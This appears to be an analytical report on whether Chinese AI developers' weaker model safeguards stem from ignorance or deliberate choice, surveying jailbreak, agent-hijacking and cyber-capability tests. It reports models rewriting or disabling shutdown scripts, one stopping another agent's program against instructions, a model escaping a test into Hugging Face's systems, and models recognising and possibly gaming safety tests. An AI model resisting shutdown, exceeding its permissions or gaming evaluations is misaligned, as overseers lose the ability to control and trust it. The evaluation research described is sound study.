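# Why Chinese AI models have weaker safeguards: ignorance or deliberate choice?

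## What the two explanations claim and what each predicts

Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of these companies let anyone download their models. Outside testers find that many of these models refuse fewer dangerous requests than the leading American ones. Their developers also publish little about safety. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch.

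Observers tend to attribute Chinese models' weaker safeguards to either ignorance or choice. In the ignorance explanation, the developer did not know the safeguards failed, had not tested for the failure, or did not know how to fix it. In the choice explanation, the developer knew of the failure and put other aims first.

Neither explanation is obviously right, because the companies are skilled enough to build near-frontier models and the country regulates them heavily. Yet the models they release have thin protection against some of the most severe kinds of misuse. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) described GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, as a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out by itself with software tools. China also has a national safety standard for generative AI services, although the introduction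 to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, says it is doubtful that the stricter parts can be enforced amid such fierce competition.

An explanation that applies only to Chinese companies would be incomplete, because some Western companies also score badly on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, gave an F to China's DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Alibaba and Z.ai, both Chinese, got a D-, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

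### The companies and the terms

Five developers matter most here. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, profile the first four:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI is a startup that makes the Kimi models, which are strongest at coding and tool use.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, has state as well as private investors, and makes the GLM models.
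- Alibaba, the listed technology group, makes the Qwen models through its cloud computing arm.
- Tencent, another technology giant, builds its own models and has put money into both Moonshot and Z.ai.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help or acting against its operators' wishes. A model-level safeguard, such as a trained habit of refusing, is part of the model and stays in the downloaded weights. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that the company runs around the model on its own service, so a downloaded copy comes without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training is the only protection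 that still applies once the weights are released. A small number of harmful training examples can undo that training. One skilled team can remove it and post the altered copy, which ordinary users can then use without any special skill. Because downloaded copies lack system-level safeguards, two honest testers can disagree about the same model if one used the company's website and the other used a downloaded copy.

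A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, instructions hidden in an email or document make an AI agent work for an attacker. Frontier risks are the severe dangers of the most capable models: help with biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and loss of human control. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic (2026), for instance, publishes system cards for its Claude models.

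### Ignorance

"They didn't know" can mean three quite different things.

The developer may be unaware of failures that others have documented. This is the most innocent version and, for well-publicised failures, the hardest to believe. Some of the documentation was Chinese. In late 2024 the Chinese research institute CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images, one of them DeepSeek's, against several kinds of attack, including the kind of planted instructions used in agent hijacking. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that CAICT did not publicly attribute scores to companies. A developer could therefore have read that Chinese models fail without learning that its own did.

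Alternatively, the developer may know that models in general fail but never have tested its own. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) lends this some support, as it found no public indication that the leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations. The SemiAnalysis count also supports it, since 813 of the 857 releases had no safety disclosure at all. But companies may run tests without publishing them. Even a developer that has tested whether its model refuses harmful questions may not know how the model behaves after someone retrains it to comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for such deliberate retraining among its priorities for open-weight models.

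Finally, the developer may have measured the problem but not know how to fix it. This is true of every developer to some extent. Tse and colleagues count durable safeguards for open weights among the field's open technical problems, because a few steps of further training often remove a model's refusals, and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have mostly hidden it rather than removed it. They find that filtering hazardous material out of the training data is the most durable method, but even that does not help when a user supplies the material later. Missing know-how is a good explanation of why safeguards fail under tampering, but a much poorer one of why an unmodified model answers a plainly dangerous question, since other developers have trained their models to refuse such questions.

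### Choice

A developer that knew of a safeguard failure and released the model anyway put another goal ahead of fixing it. Four goals are plausible, and a developer could have had more than one.

One reason to skimp on safeguards is speed. Testing takes time, repairs take more, and a rival may release next week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a "race to the bottom" in which competition drives companies to cut safety precautions step by step, and notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. A company in any country has an ordinary commercial reason to skimp if it loses money from a late release but not from a cyberattack on somebody else.

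Another is openness. Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which wide adoption brings improvements, which bring more adoption. By March 2026 other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Meinhardt and colleagues add that open release earns researchers credibility abroad and gives companies many users, whom they hope to steer towards paid products. A developer with these motives knowingly gives up its system-level safeguards for these benefits, but it need not be indifferent to danger. Developers can also open a model in stages. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

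Another possible reason for weaker safeguards is helpfulness, since a model that refuses less is more useful to people whose honest questions sound alarming. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes an example from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. This is a strong example for people who think American models refuse too much, but it concerns cyber defence, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and it doesn't justify explaining how to culture a pathogen. It also isn't evidence of intent, because users can't tell whether a model is obliging because its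 developer wanted it to be or because nobody got round to training it otherwise.

The last possible explanation is that Chinese labs and regulators differ from their Western counterparts on which risks matter. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts close to China's regulators told one American visitor that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The resulting account, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, says that weapons misuse received comparatively little attention and that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Sources disagree about how large the difference is. After DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) saw a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers.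 China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about reading Western priorities into the same commitments.

A developer can also accept the Western list of dangers but disagree about how much its own models add to them. An open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept that argument in principle and recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. A lab some months behind its American rivals could believe this in good faith, though the argument weakens as the lab catches up.

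The line between this kind of choice and ignorance is blurry, so this report counts a developer's judgment that a failure is unimportant as a choice only if the developer looked at the evidence first. Otherwise the judgment counts as ignorance, however confidently the developer states it.

### Lack of means, and doing what the law requires

Two more explanations compete with the main pair. The lack-of-means explanation is that the developer lacked the money, staff, computing power or time to strengthen its safeguards. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several people Graylin and colleagues spoke to in Shanghai argued that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. They also want the restrictions lifted, which is a reason to give their argument less weight. A shortage of money looks less and less plausible for the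 biggest developers. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). But that is little evidence of what DeepSeek could afford in 2024, and even a well-funded lab can't quickly obtain restricted chips.

Weak safeguards that result from a lack of resources can also be partly a choice. A lab with few chips still decides what to run on them, and if it uses nearly all of them to make its model more capable, it has put capability ahead of safeguards. Whether it uses additional chips for safeguards would help show how much the shortage was the reason.

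The legal-compliance explanation is that developers build the safeguards that Chinese regulators require and few others. In the Shanghai account, Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and the authorities worry mainly about content that breaks state rules. The Future of Life Institute likewise criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for "passive deference to regulation". This explains why a model could be strict about politics and lax about weapons, but not why a company stopped at the legal minimum. The company may not have known about the other dangers, or it may have chosen not to spend money on them, so legal compliance doesn't settle whether the cause is ignorance or deliberate choice.

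### Who knew, and when

Some people in a company may know of a weakness that others don't. Alibaba, for example, splits safety between the team that builds Qwen and a separate security team in the wider group. A researcher may measure a weakness and publish the result while the people who set the release date see only the benchmark scores and never learn of it. For any particular failure, it is therefore better to ask which people knew of it and whether they had the power to delay a release than to ask whether "the developer" knew.

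What a developer knows can also change over time. Three of the contributors to the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues work at Z.ai, so by then some people at Z.ai understood very well how easily users can strip an open model of its safeguards. That doesn't establish what Z.ai knew when it released GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Later attitudes don't establish earlier ones either. Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference in both 2025 and 2026, saw a major evolution in Chinese thinking on safety between the two.

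### What each explanation predicts

Distinguishing the two explanations is useful only if they lead to different predictions. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation alone accounted for the weaker safeguards.

| Explanation | Published tests | Reaction to outside findings | Unevenness across kinds of harm | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: unaware of documented failures | None on the failure in question | Surprise, then a repair | Gaps wherever the developer has not followed the research | Fast once told |
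| Ignorance: never tested its own model | Scores for ability, none for safety | A re-test, then a repair | Gaps wherever nobody looked | Fast after the first test |
| Ignorance: no know-how | Weakness reported, with partial remedies | Agreement, interest in methods | Gaps where the problem is hard for everyone | Slow until a method appears |
| Choice: speed | Few, and after launch | Promises for the next version | Gaps where testing takes longest | Slow while rivals hurry |
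| Choice: openness | Possibly frank | Agreement, with responsibility passed to users | Company's own service strong, downloaded copy weak | Slow while weights stay open |
| Choice: helpfulness | Excessive refusal reported as a fault | Defence of the answers | Gaps in subjects with honest uses, such as hacking | Slow, barring a scandal |
| Choice: different judgement of risk | Only on risks the developer ranks high | Dispute over importance | Strong on its own priorities, weak on others | Follows arguments and incidents |
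| Lack of means | Few and narrow | Agreement, with a plea of cost | Gaps where tests are expensive | Follows money and chips |
| Legal compliance | Results for the regulator, few for the public | A wait for new rules | Matches what the law lists | Jumps when the law changes |

Unevenness is probably the most informative column. Developers train refusals in much the same way whatever the subject, so if a model reliably refuses one sort of request, its developer knows how to train refusals. If the model then answers questions about weapons, general incompetence is a poor explanation. A lack of specialist knowledge may still explain it, because somebody has to know enough biology to recognise the dangerous questions. Unevenness does little to separate legal compliance from a different judgement of risk, because a company that shares its government's priorities and one that merely obeys them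 will build nearly the same safeguards. To distinguish those two, one has to wait until the law changes and see which companies had already changed their safeguards.

Reactions to outside findings are harder to interpret. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, published tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but after a warning of imminent shutdown it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. With an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, that fell to 2%. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). An indifferent company and a busy one hearing the news for the first time could both have failed to respond that day. The behavior of the next few versions will be better evidence than the company's response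 to reporters.

### Weighing evidence: an invented example

Hardly any single observation settles the question, so we have to combine several, and a little arithmetic helps us weigh them fairly. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose someone starts at even odds between ignorance and choice for a certain developer, and then learns two things. First, the developer has published a weakness of its own model. Say the probability of that is 0.05 if the developer is ignorant and 0.5 if it made a choice. Second, its founder never mentions danger in public. Say the probability of that is 0.9 under ignorance and 0.7 under choice, because founders who know of dangers often keep quiet as well. To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio of the two probabilities for each observation:

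1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.05) × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 1 × 10 × 0.78 ≈ 7.8

The odds are now about 7.8 to 1 in favour of deliberate choice, a probability of roughly 89%. The publication accounts for nearly all of the change. The founder's silence favours ignorance only slightly, because silence is common under either explanation. DeepSeek's case is similar, since it has published safety results while its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has stayed silent on danger.

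The calculation depends on several assumptions, above all that the two observations are independent given either explanation, which may well be false. A company candid enough to publish its weaknesses probably has a founder who is freer than most to discuss them, so that founder's silence would be more surprising than usual. If this lowers the probability of silence under the deliberate-choice explanation from 0.7 to 0.4, the odds fall to about 4.4 to 1. Counting one fact several times is a worse mistake. Treating three articles about the same published weakness as separate factors of 10 would give odds of 1,000 to 1 before counting the founder's silence.

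The result also depends on what "ignorance" means. The figure of 0.05 suits a developer that is unaware of the failure or never tested for it. It is too low for a developer that understands the failure but can't fix it, since that developer might publish quite readily in the hope of getting help. Using 0.4 instead gives odds of about 0.97 to 1, which is where they started. A published weakness is therefore strong evidence that somebody at the company knew about it, but it reveals almost nothing about whether they could have done something about it.

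The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 for ignorance would end at only about 2 to 1 for choice. The calculation leaves out lack of means and legal compliance, either of which could be the real explanation.

### Why the answer matters

The two explanations have different remedies. Ignorance takes little effort to fix, because other people can publish what they have learned. A developer that is unaware of a failure needs a readable account of it, preferably in Chinese. One that has never tested its model needs a test that is easy to run, such as the one *The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers, or an invitation to join someone else's. CAICT already works with a Chinese industry alliance to bring developers into its safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer that lacks know-how needs someone to share the methods.

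None of this does much if weak safeguards are a deliberate choice. A company that has read the papers and released its model anyway won't change course because of another paper on the same failure. It will change when its incentives change, for instance when big customers demand test results or a court makes it pay for harm, or when someone persuades it that it has misjudged the risk. The choice of argument matters here. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about AI escaping human control to gain little support from Chinese authorities, and think that joint work against people who would misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects.

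Mistaking one explanation for the other leads outsiders to the wrong response. If they take a deliberate choice for ignorance, they will keep explaining jailbreaks to people who already understand them. The opposite mistake may lead them to threaten or sanction a developer that would have fixed the problem if someone had sent it the test results.

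## Where safety tests find Chinese models weaker

Most of the published evidence on Chinese models' safeguards comes from two kinds of test. In a refusal test, the tester sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and counts how many it answers. In a hijacking test, the tester tries to hijack a model while it does an office task as an agent, and counts how often the attack works. Since early 2025, Chinese models have generally done worse than the leading American ones on both tests, though the margin varies widely with the model, the subject and the test method.

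### DeepSeek in 2025

The first result to get wide attention came within weeks of R1's release. Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. They ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each request, and people checked the automatic scoring. R1 blocked none of the 50 requests, and the test cost less than $50.

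Other companies' models failed too, some nearly as badly. The same attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Futurism's *deepseek failed every security test* reports a 96% failure rate for Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model. With 50 requests, chance could easily explain the difference between Llama's 48 failures and R1's 50, but not the difference between R1's 50 and o1-preview's 13.

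Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised the model's safety mechanisms. This is a guess, because the researchers tested only finished models and never varied the training. Llama's score is a reason to doubt it, since Meta is not known for training its models cheaply.

A larger comparison followed in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Even R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on that model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow planted instructions.

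The gap in individual hijacking tests is as wide as the average gap. R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, as Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, compared with none for the leading American model, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. These tests took place in a simulated office with no real victims.

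Among CAISI's American reference models, gpt-oss is the fairest comparison for DeepSeek because its weights are also open. CAISI's headline figures pool those models, so they don't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, thought the comparison was rigged. In *the demonization of deepseek*, he complained that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and he attributed the jailbreak result to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. He wrongly suggested that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, when the comparison included gpt-oss. But his broader claim, that open models generally have weak safeguards and DeepSeek's are typical, can be tested.

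### Open-weight models against each other

Cisco ran such a test that November. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on eight open-weight models, first with 1,024 single messages per model and then over whole conversations. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Developer | Country | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
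| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Country of origin doesn't predict a model's results well here. On single messages, the three Chinese models average 12.7% and the five Western models 13.3%, which is almost the same. On conversations, the averages are 71% and 60%, but the Western average rises to 68% without Gemma, a tiny model that few people would choose for serious work. Z.ai's model did better on conversations than those of Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and DeepSeek's did better than Meta's and Mistral's.

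Hartford had a point, but the results for gpt-oss contradict the simple version of it. The smaller gpt-oss model is also open, and attackers succeeded against it half as often as against DeepSeek V3.1. Evidently, a developer can release an open-weight model that is better trained to refuse than DeepSeek's.

The comparison is rough. Another language model graded the answers, and Cisco warns of false positives and negatives. The models also differ enormously in size, and a very small model may resist attacks spread over a long conversation partly because it can't follow the conversation.

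A public contest produced similar results for hijacking. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants could not deliberately favour one model or target Chinese ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. The success rate was 5.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 4.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 2.0% for GPT-5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

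The rates are low partly because they count every attempt, including clumsy ones, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's 37% or 48%. The ranking is more useful. All three Chinese developers did worse than OpenAI and Anthropic but better than Google, which is short of neither chips nor safety researchers. In this debate, "leading American models" often means Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Safeguards can differ greatly between models from the same company, so claims about DeepSeek's safeguards need to specify the model. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad set of safety tests, includes two variants of DeepSeek's V3.2. Without any attack, the standard variant gave harmful output in 0.33% of cases and the Speciale variant in 11.67%. With jailbreaks, Speciale's rate rose to 45.33%, while Claude models stayed close to zero.

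### GLM-5.2: one model, several kinds of harm

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful test for judging motive because it covers several kinds of harm in a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its results the following month. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

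CAISI first made 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Because much hacking is legitimate security testing that companies pay for, it gave each request a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Its compliance was far below the 94% that CAISI had recorded for R1-0528 less than a year earlier, though the requests and the developer were different.

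When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer, the result changed completely and the model never refused. The tasks came from ExploitBench, which is built from known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and has to write a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI ran ten of these tasks, allowed up to 300 messages for each, and recorded how far each model got before it or its filters stopped the work.

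With only ten tasks, a model that refuses none could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 26% by the usual 95% standard. The tasks also all involve one piece of software, so they provide less information than ten unrelated tasks would. Even so, the contrast with the first test is too large to be due to chance. CAISI interprets the result to mean that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyber offence when the request isn't framed in an overtly malicious way.

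The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Not everyone would count that in Claude's favour, because the same caution left Hugging Face without help from commercial American models when it investigated its own break-in.

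In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but far more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer counts as compliance. The result measures the model's willingness to help, not how much its answers would help an attacker.

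GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI used 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious goals and three hiding places: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each combination, it picked the attack that had worked best in a trial round. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran a second experiment in which an automated system kept refining its attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This experiment used only one goal and one hiding place, so it deserves less weight.

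Z.ai had published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't tell from the release whether the company knew about either the strong or the weak results.

### Later models from Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2 came out. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

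Kimi K3 was also better at this work than GLM-5.2. One test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders watching it, which made it easier to attack than most real ones.

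The assessment is informative as a test of ability but less informative as a comparison of safeguards, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see what those models could do at full strength. It shows that Kimi K3 didn't refuse, but it provides no American refusal rate for comparison. The testers also called the work preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests.

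UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise reports that safeguards barely interfered with tests of two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the refusals did not persist.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used DeepSeek's own online interface and found that V4-Pro still had a publicly known weakness of the company's previous model.

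Two Chinese groups have since tested how DeepSeek's models behave as agents. Fangcun's October 2026 study of V4.1 Flash consisted of 34 evaluations. According to AsiaOne, Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek and used the public interface. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. Adding one sentence of instruction reduced disabled shutdowns from 39% to 2%, so careful operators can prevent most of them, but the model's default behaviour is poor when nobody thinks to add that sentence.

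Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) followed in November. Unusually, DeepSeek commissioned it. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Faisal reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) that the tests covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In 40% of the relevant cases, V4 Pro without added guardrails rewrote the script meant to shut it down. Concordia AI stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in live use.

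The two shutdown results agree closely, which makes a fluke less likely. But they are not evidence of a gap between countries. Testing for one would require running the leading American models through the same scripts.

### Downloaded models and hosted services

The most serious problem with the American government's comparisons is that the Chinese and American models ran under different conditions. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It reached the American models through their developers' cloud services. In the safeguard and hijacking tests, those services had their system-level safeguards switched on, including any special filters the developer had set up for dangerous subjects. Some American refusals could therefore have come from a filter rather than the model, which wasn't possible for the Chinese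 models.

CAISI acknowledges this and warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results. Its comparison is fair for judging the risk of misuse, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 without filters but can't download Opus 4.8. Judging how much effort each developer put into training its model to refuse would require testing all the models without filters.

CAISI could probably have run that second comparison, because it had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, which it used to measure the models' abilities. But it published no refusal rates for those versions, so we can't tell how much of the biology gap comes from the American models' better training and how much from their filters.

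This problem most weakens the finding people quote most often, the size of the gap between Chinese and American models. It affects other findings much less. It can't explain why GLM-5.2 refused malicious questions but accepted exploit work, because CAISI ran the same copy of the model both times. It also can't explain why GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models in biology, since all of them ran without filters. Nor can it explain the weakness that FAR.AI found, because FAR.AI tested through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added any filter.

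### Testers with an interest

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered its evaluation of DeepSeek. When CAISI released the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore has a reason to choose tests on which Chinese models look bad and to lead with the worst numbers.

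There is little sign that the findings were invented or distorted. The GLM-5.2 report credits the model with strong resistance to public hijacking attacks and with refusing most malicious cyber requests, which propaganda would be unlikely to include. Testers with different interests also found serious failures. One was Fangcun, a Chinese tester that had no contract with DeepSeek. Another was Concordia AI, which published the 40% figure even though DeepSeek had paid it.

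Cisco sells products that test and protect AI models, so it benefits when customers worry about their models' built-in safeguards. That incentive applies equally to its results on Llama and Mistral, so it is no particular reason to distrust the figures for Chinese models.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Fangcun reported that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai fictional scenarios in which someone threatens the model's goals or its continued operation. Within a few months, the rate at which Chinese models recognised such scenarios as tests rose from almost zero to near the American level. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 4.5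 Opus was close to 80%.

Models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. If so, all the results make models look safer than they are, and results from before 2026 do this more for American models, because those were the ones that detected the tests. Part of the measured gap in agents' behaviour would then come from American models being better at detecting tests. But a model that treats a scenario as fiction may also disable a shutdown script because nothing real is at stake, in which case the 39% figure would be too high.

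How a model interprets the situation probably matters less in plain refusal tests. If a model answers dangerous biology questions in detail, it has provided that information regardless of how it interpreted the situation.

### What the results suggest about motive

A model's score on a jailbreak test doesn't make either ignorance or deliberate choice a more likely explanation for its weak safeguards. Two developers could each release a model that answers 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, even if one never ran a jailbreak test and the other ran it, saw the 94% and released the model on schedule. An outside tester would get the same score from both. The same applies to a 100% failure rate, which people tend to assume is deliberate, because a company that never tested its model could also get that result.

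GLM-5.2 refuses malicious cyber requests even under many public jailbreaks, which shows that Z.ai knows how to train a model to refuse. That rules out the simplest form of the ignorance explanation, that the company lacks the basic skill. DeepSeek seems to have the skill too, since the standard V3.2 scored 0.33% without attacks. Speciale's much higher score then means that DeepSeek either didn't check that variant before releasing it or checked it and didn't mind the result.

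GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking fits a commercial motive. A company whose agent leaks a customer's passwords can expect to lose the customer, but it loses nothing directly when its model helps a stranger with a pathogen. A developer that put paying users first would protect against hijacking before biological misuse, and CAISI's results fit that pattern. The resistance could also be a side effect of a more capable model. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to hijacking, so this isn't a safe assumption, but one model's results can't rule it out.

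The exploit tasks are harder to interpret. Z.ai may have deliberately favoured helpfulness because it decided that security professionals need a model that does this work. It may equally have trained and tested its refusals on openly malicious requests, seen good scores, and concluded that cyber misuse was under control. The company would then not have known about the failure until someone gave the model an exploit task without showing malicious intent. This kind of ignorance would also produce the results that CAISI measured.

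The biology results are ambiguous for a different reason. Z.ai's model refused more than its Chinese rivals, so someone had probably worked on biology safeguards. It still refused far less than the American models, which could be because the work was a lower priority or because Z.ai lacked people who can tell a dangerous question from a textbook one. Even the size of this gap is uncertain, because we don't know how much filters contributed to the American results.

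CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A company that tests its safeguards mainly in Chinese could reach a different conclusion about its model than an American laboratory that tests in English.

The best evidence against ignorance in these tests is their timing. Cisco's result on R1 was in the international press by early February 2025, and Dyos noted in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (2025) that a reporter had asked DeepSeek about it. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in late May and V3.1 in August, and CAISI found both highly vulnerable to common jailbreaks. It is very hard to believe that nobody at DeepSeek had heard by then that its models were easy to jailbreak. V4-Pro still had the weakness in 2026, which also suggests that DeepSeek knew, although the right engineers may not have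 read the public reports.

Even if DeepSeek knew about the problem, it may have tried and failed to fix it, had no computing power to spare, or cared more about the next release. The American models' 8% shows that some developers could do much better in 2025, but not that DeepSeek could have done so by August. DeepSeek's own tests, some of them published, are better evidence of what its researchers had measured and when.

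## What developers' own papers show they knew

On September 17, 2025, about eight months after R1's release, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper comes with a long safety report in which DeepSeek describes how easily people can get dangerous answers out of R1. This is the most direct evidence against the ignorance explanation, because it shows that DeepSeek knew about the weakness. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

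### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek tested R1 by itself, as people download it, and again with what the company calls its risk control system. After each exchange, this system checks the user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds one, it sends the exchange and a list of safety rules to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, whose review determines whether the service withdraws the answer. The rules are broad. They forbid help with hacking and with making weapons, drugs or controlled biochemicals, as well as predictions of an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months.

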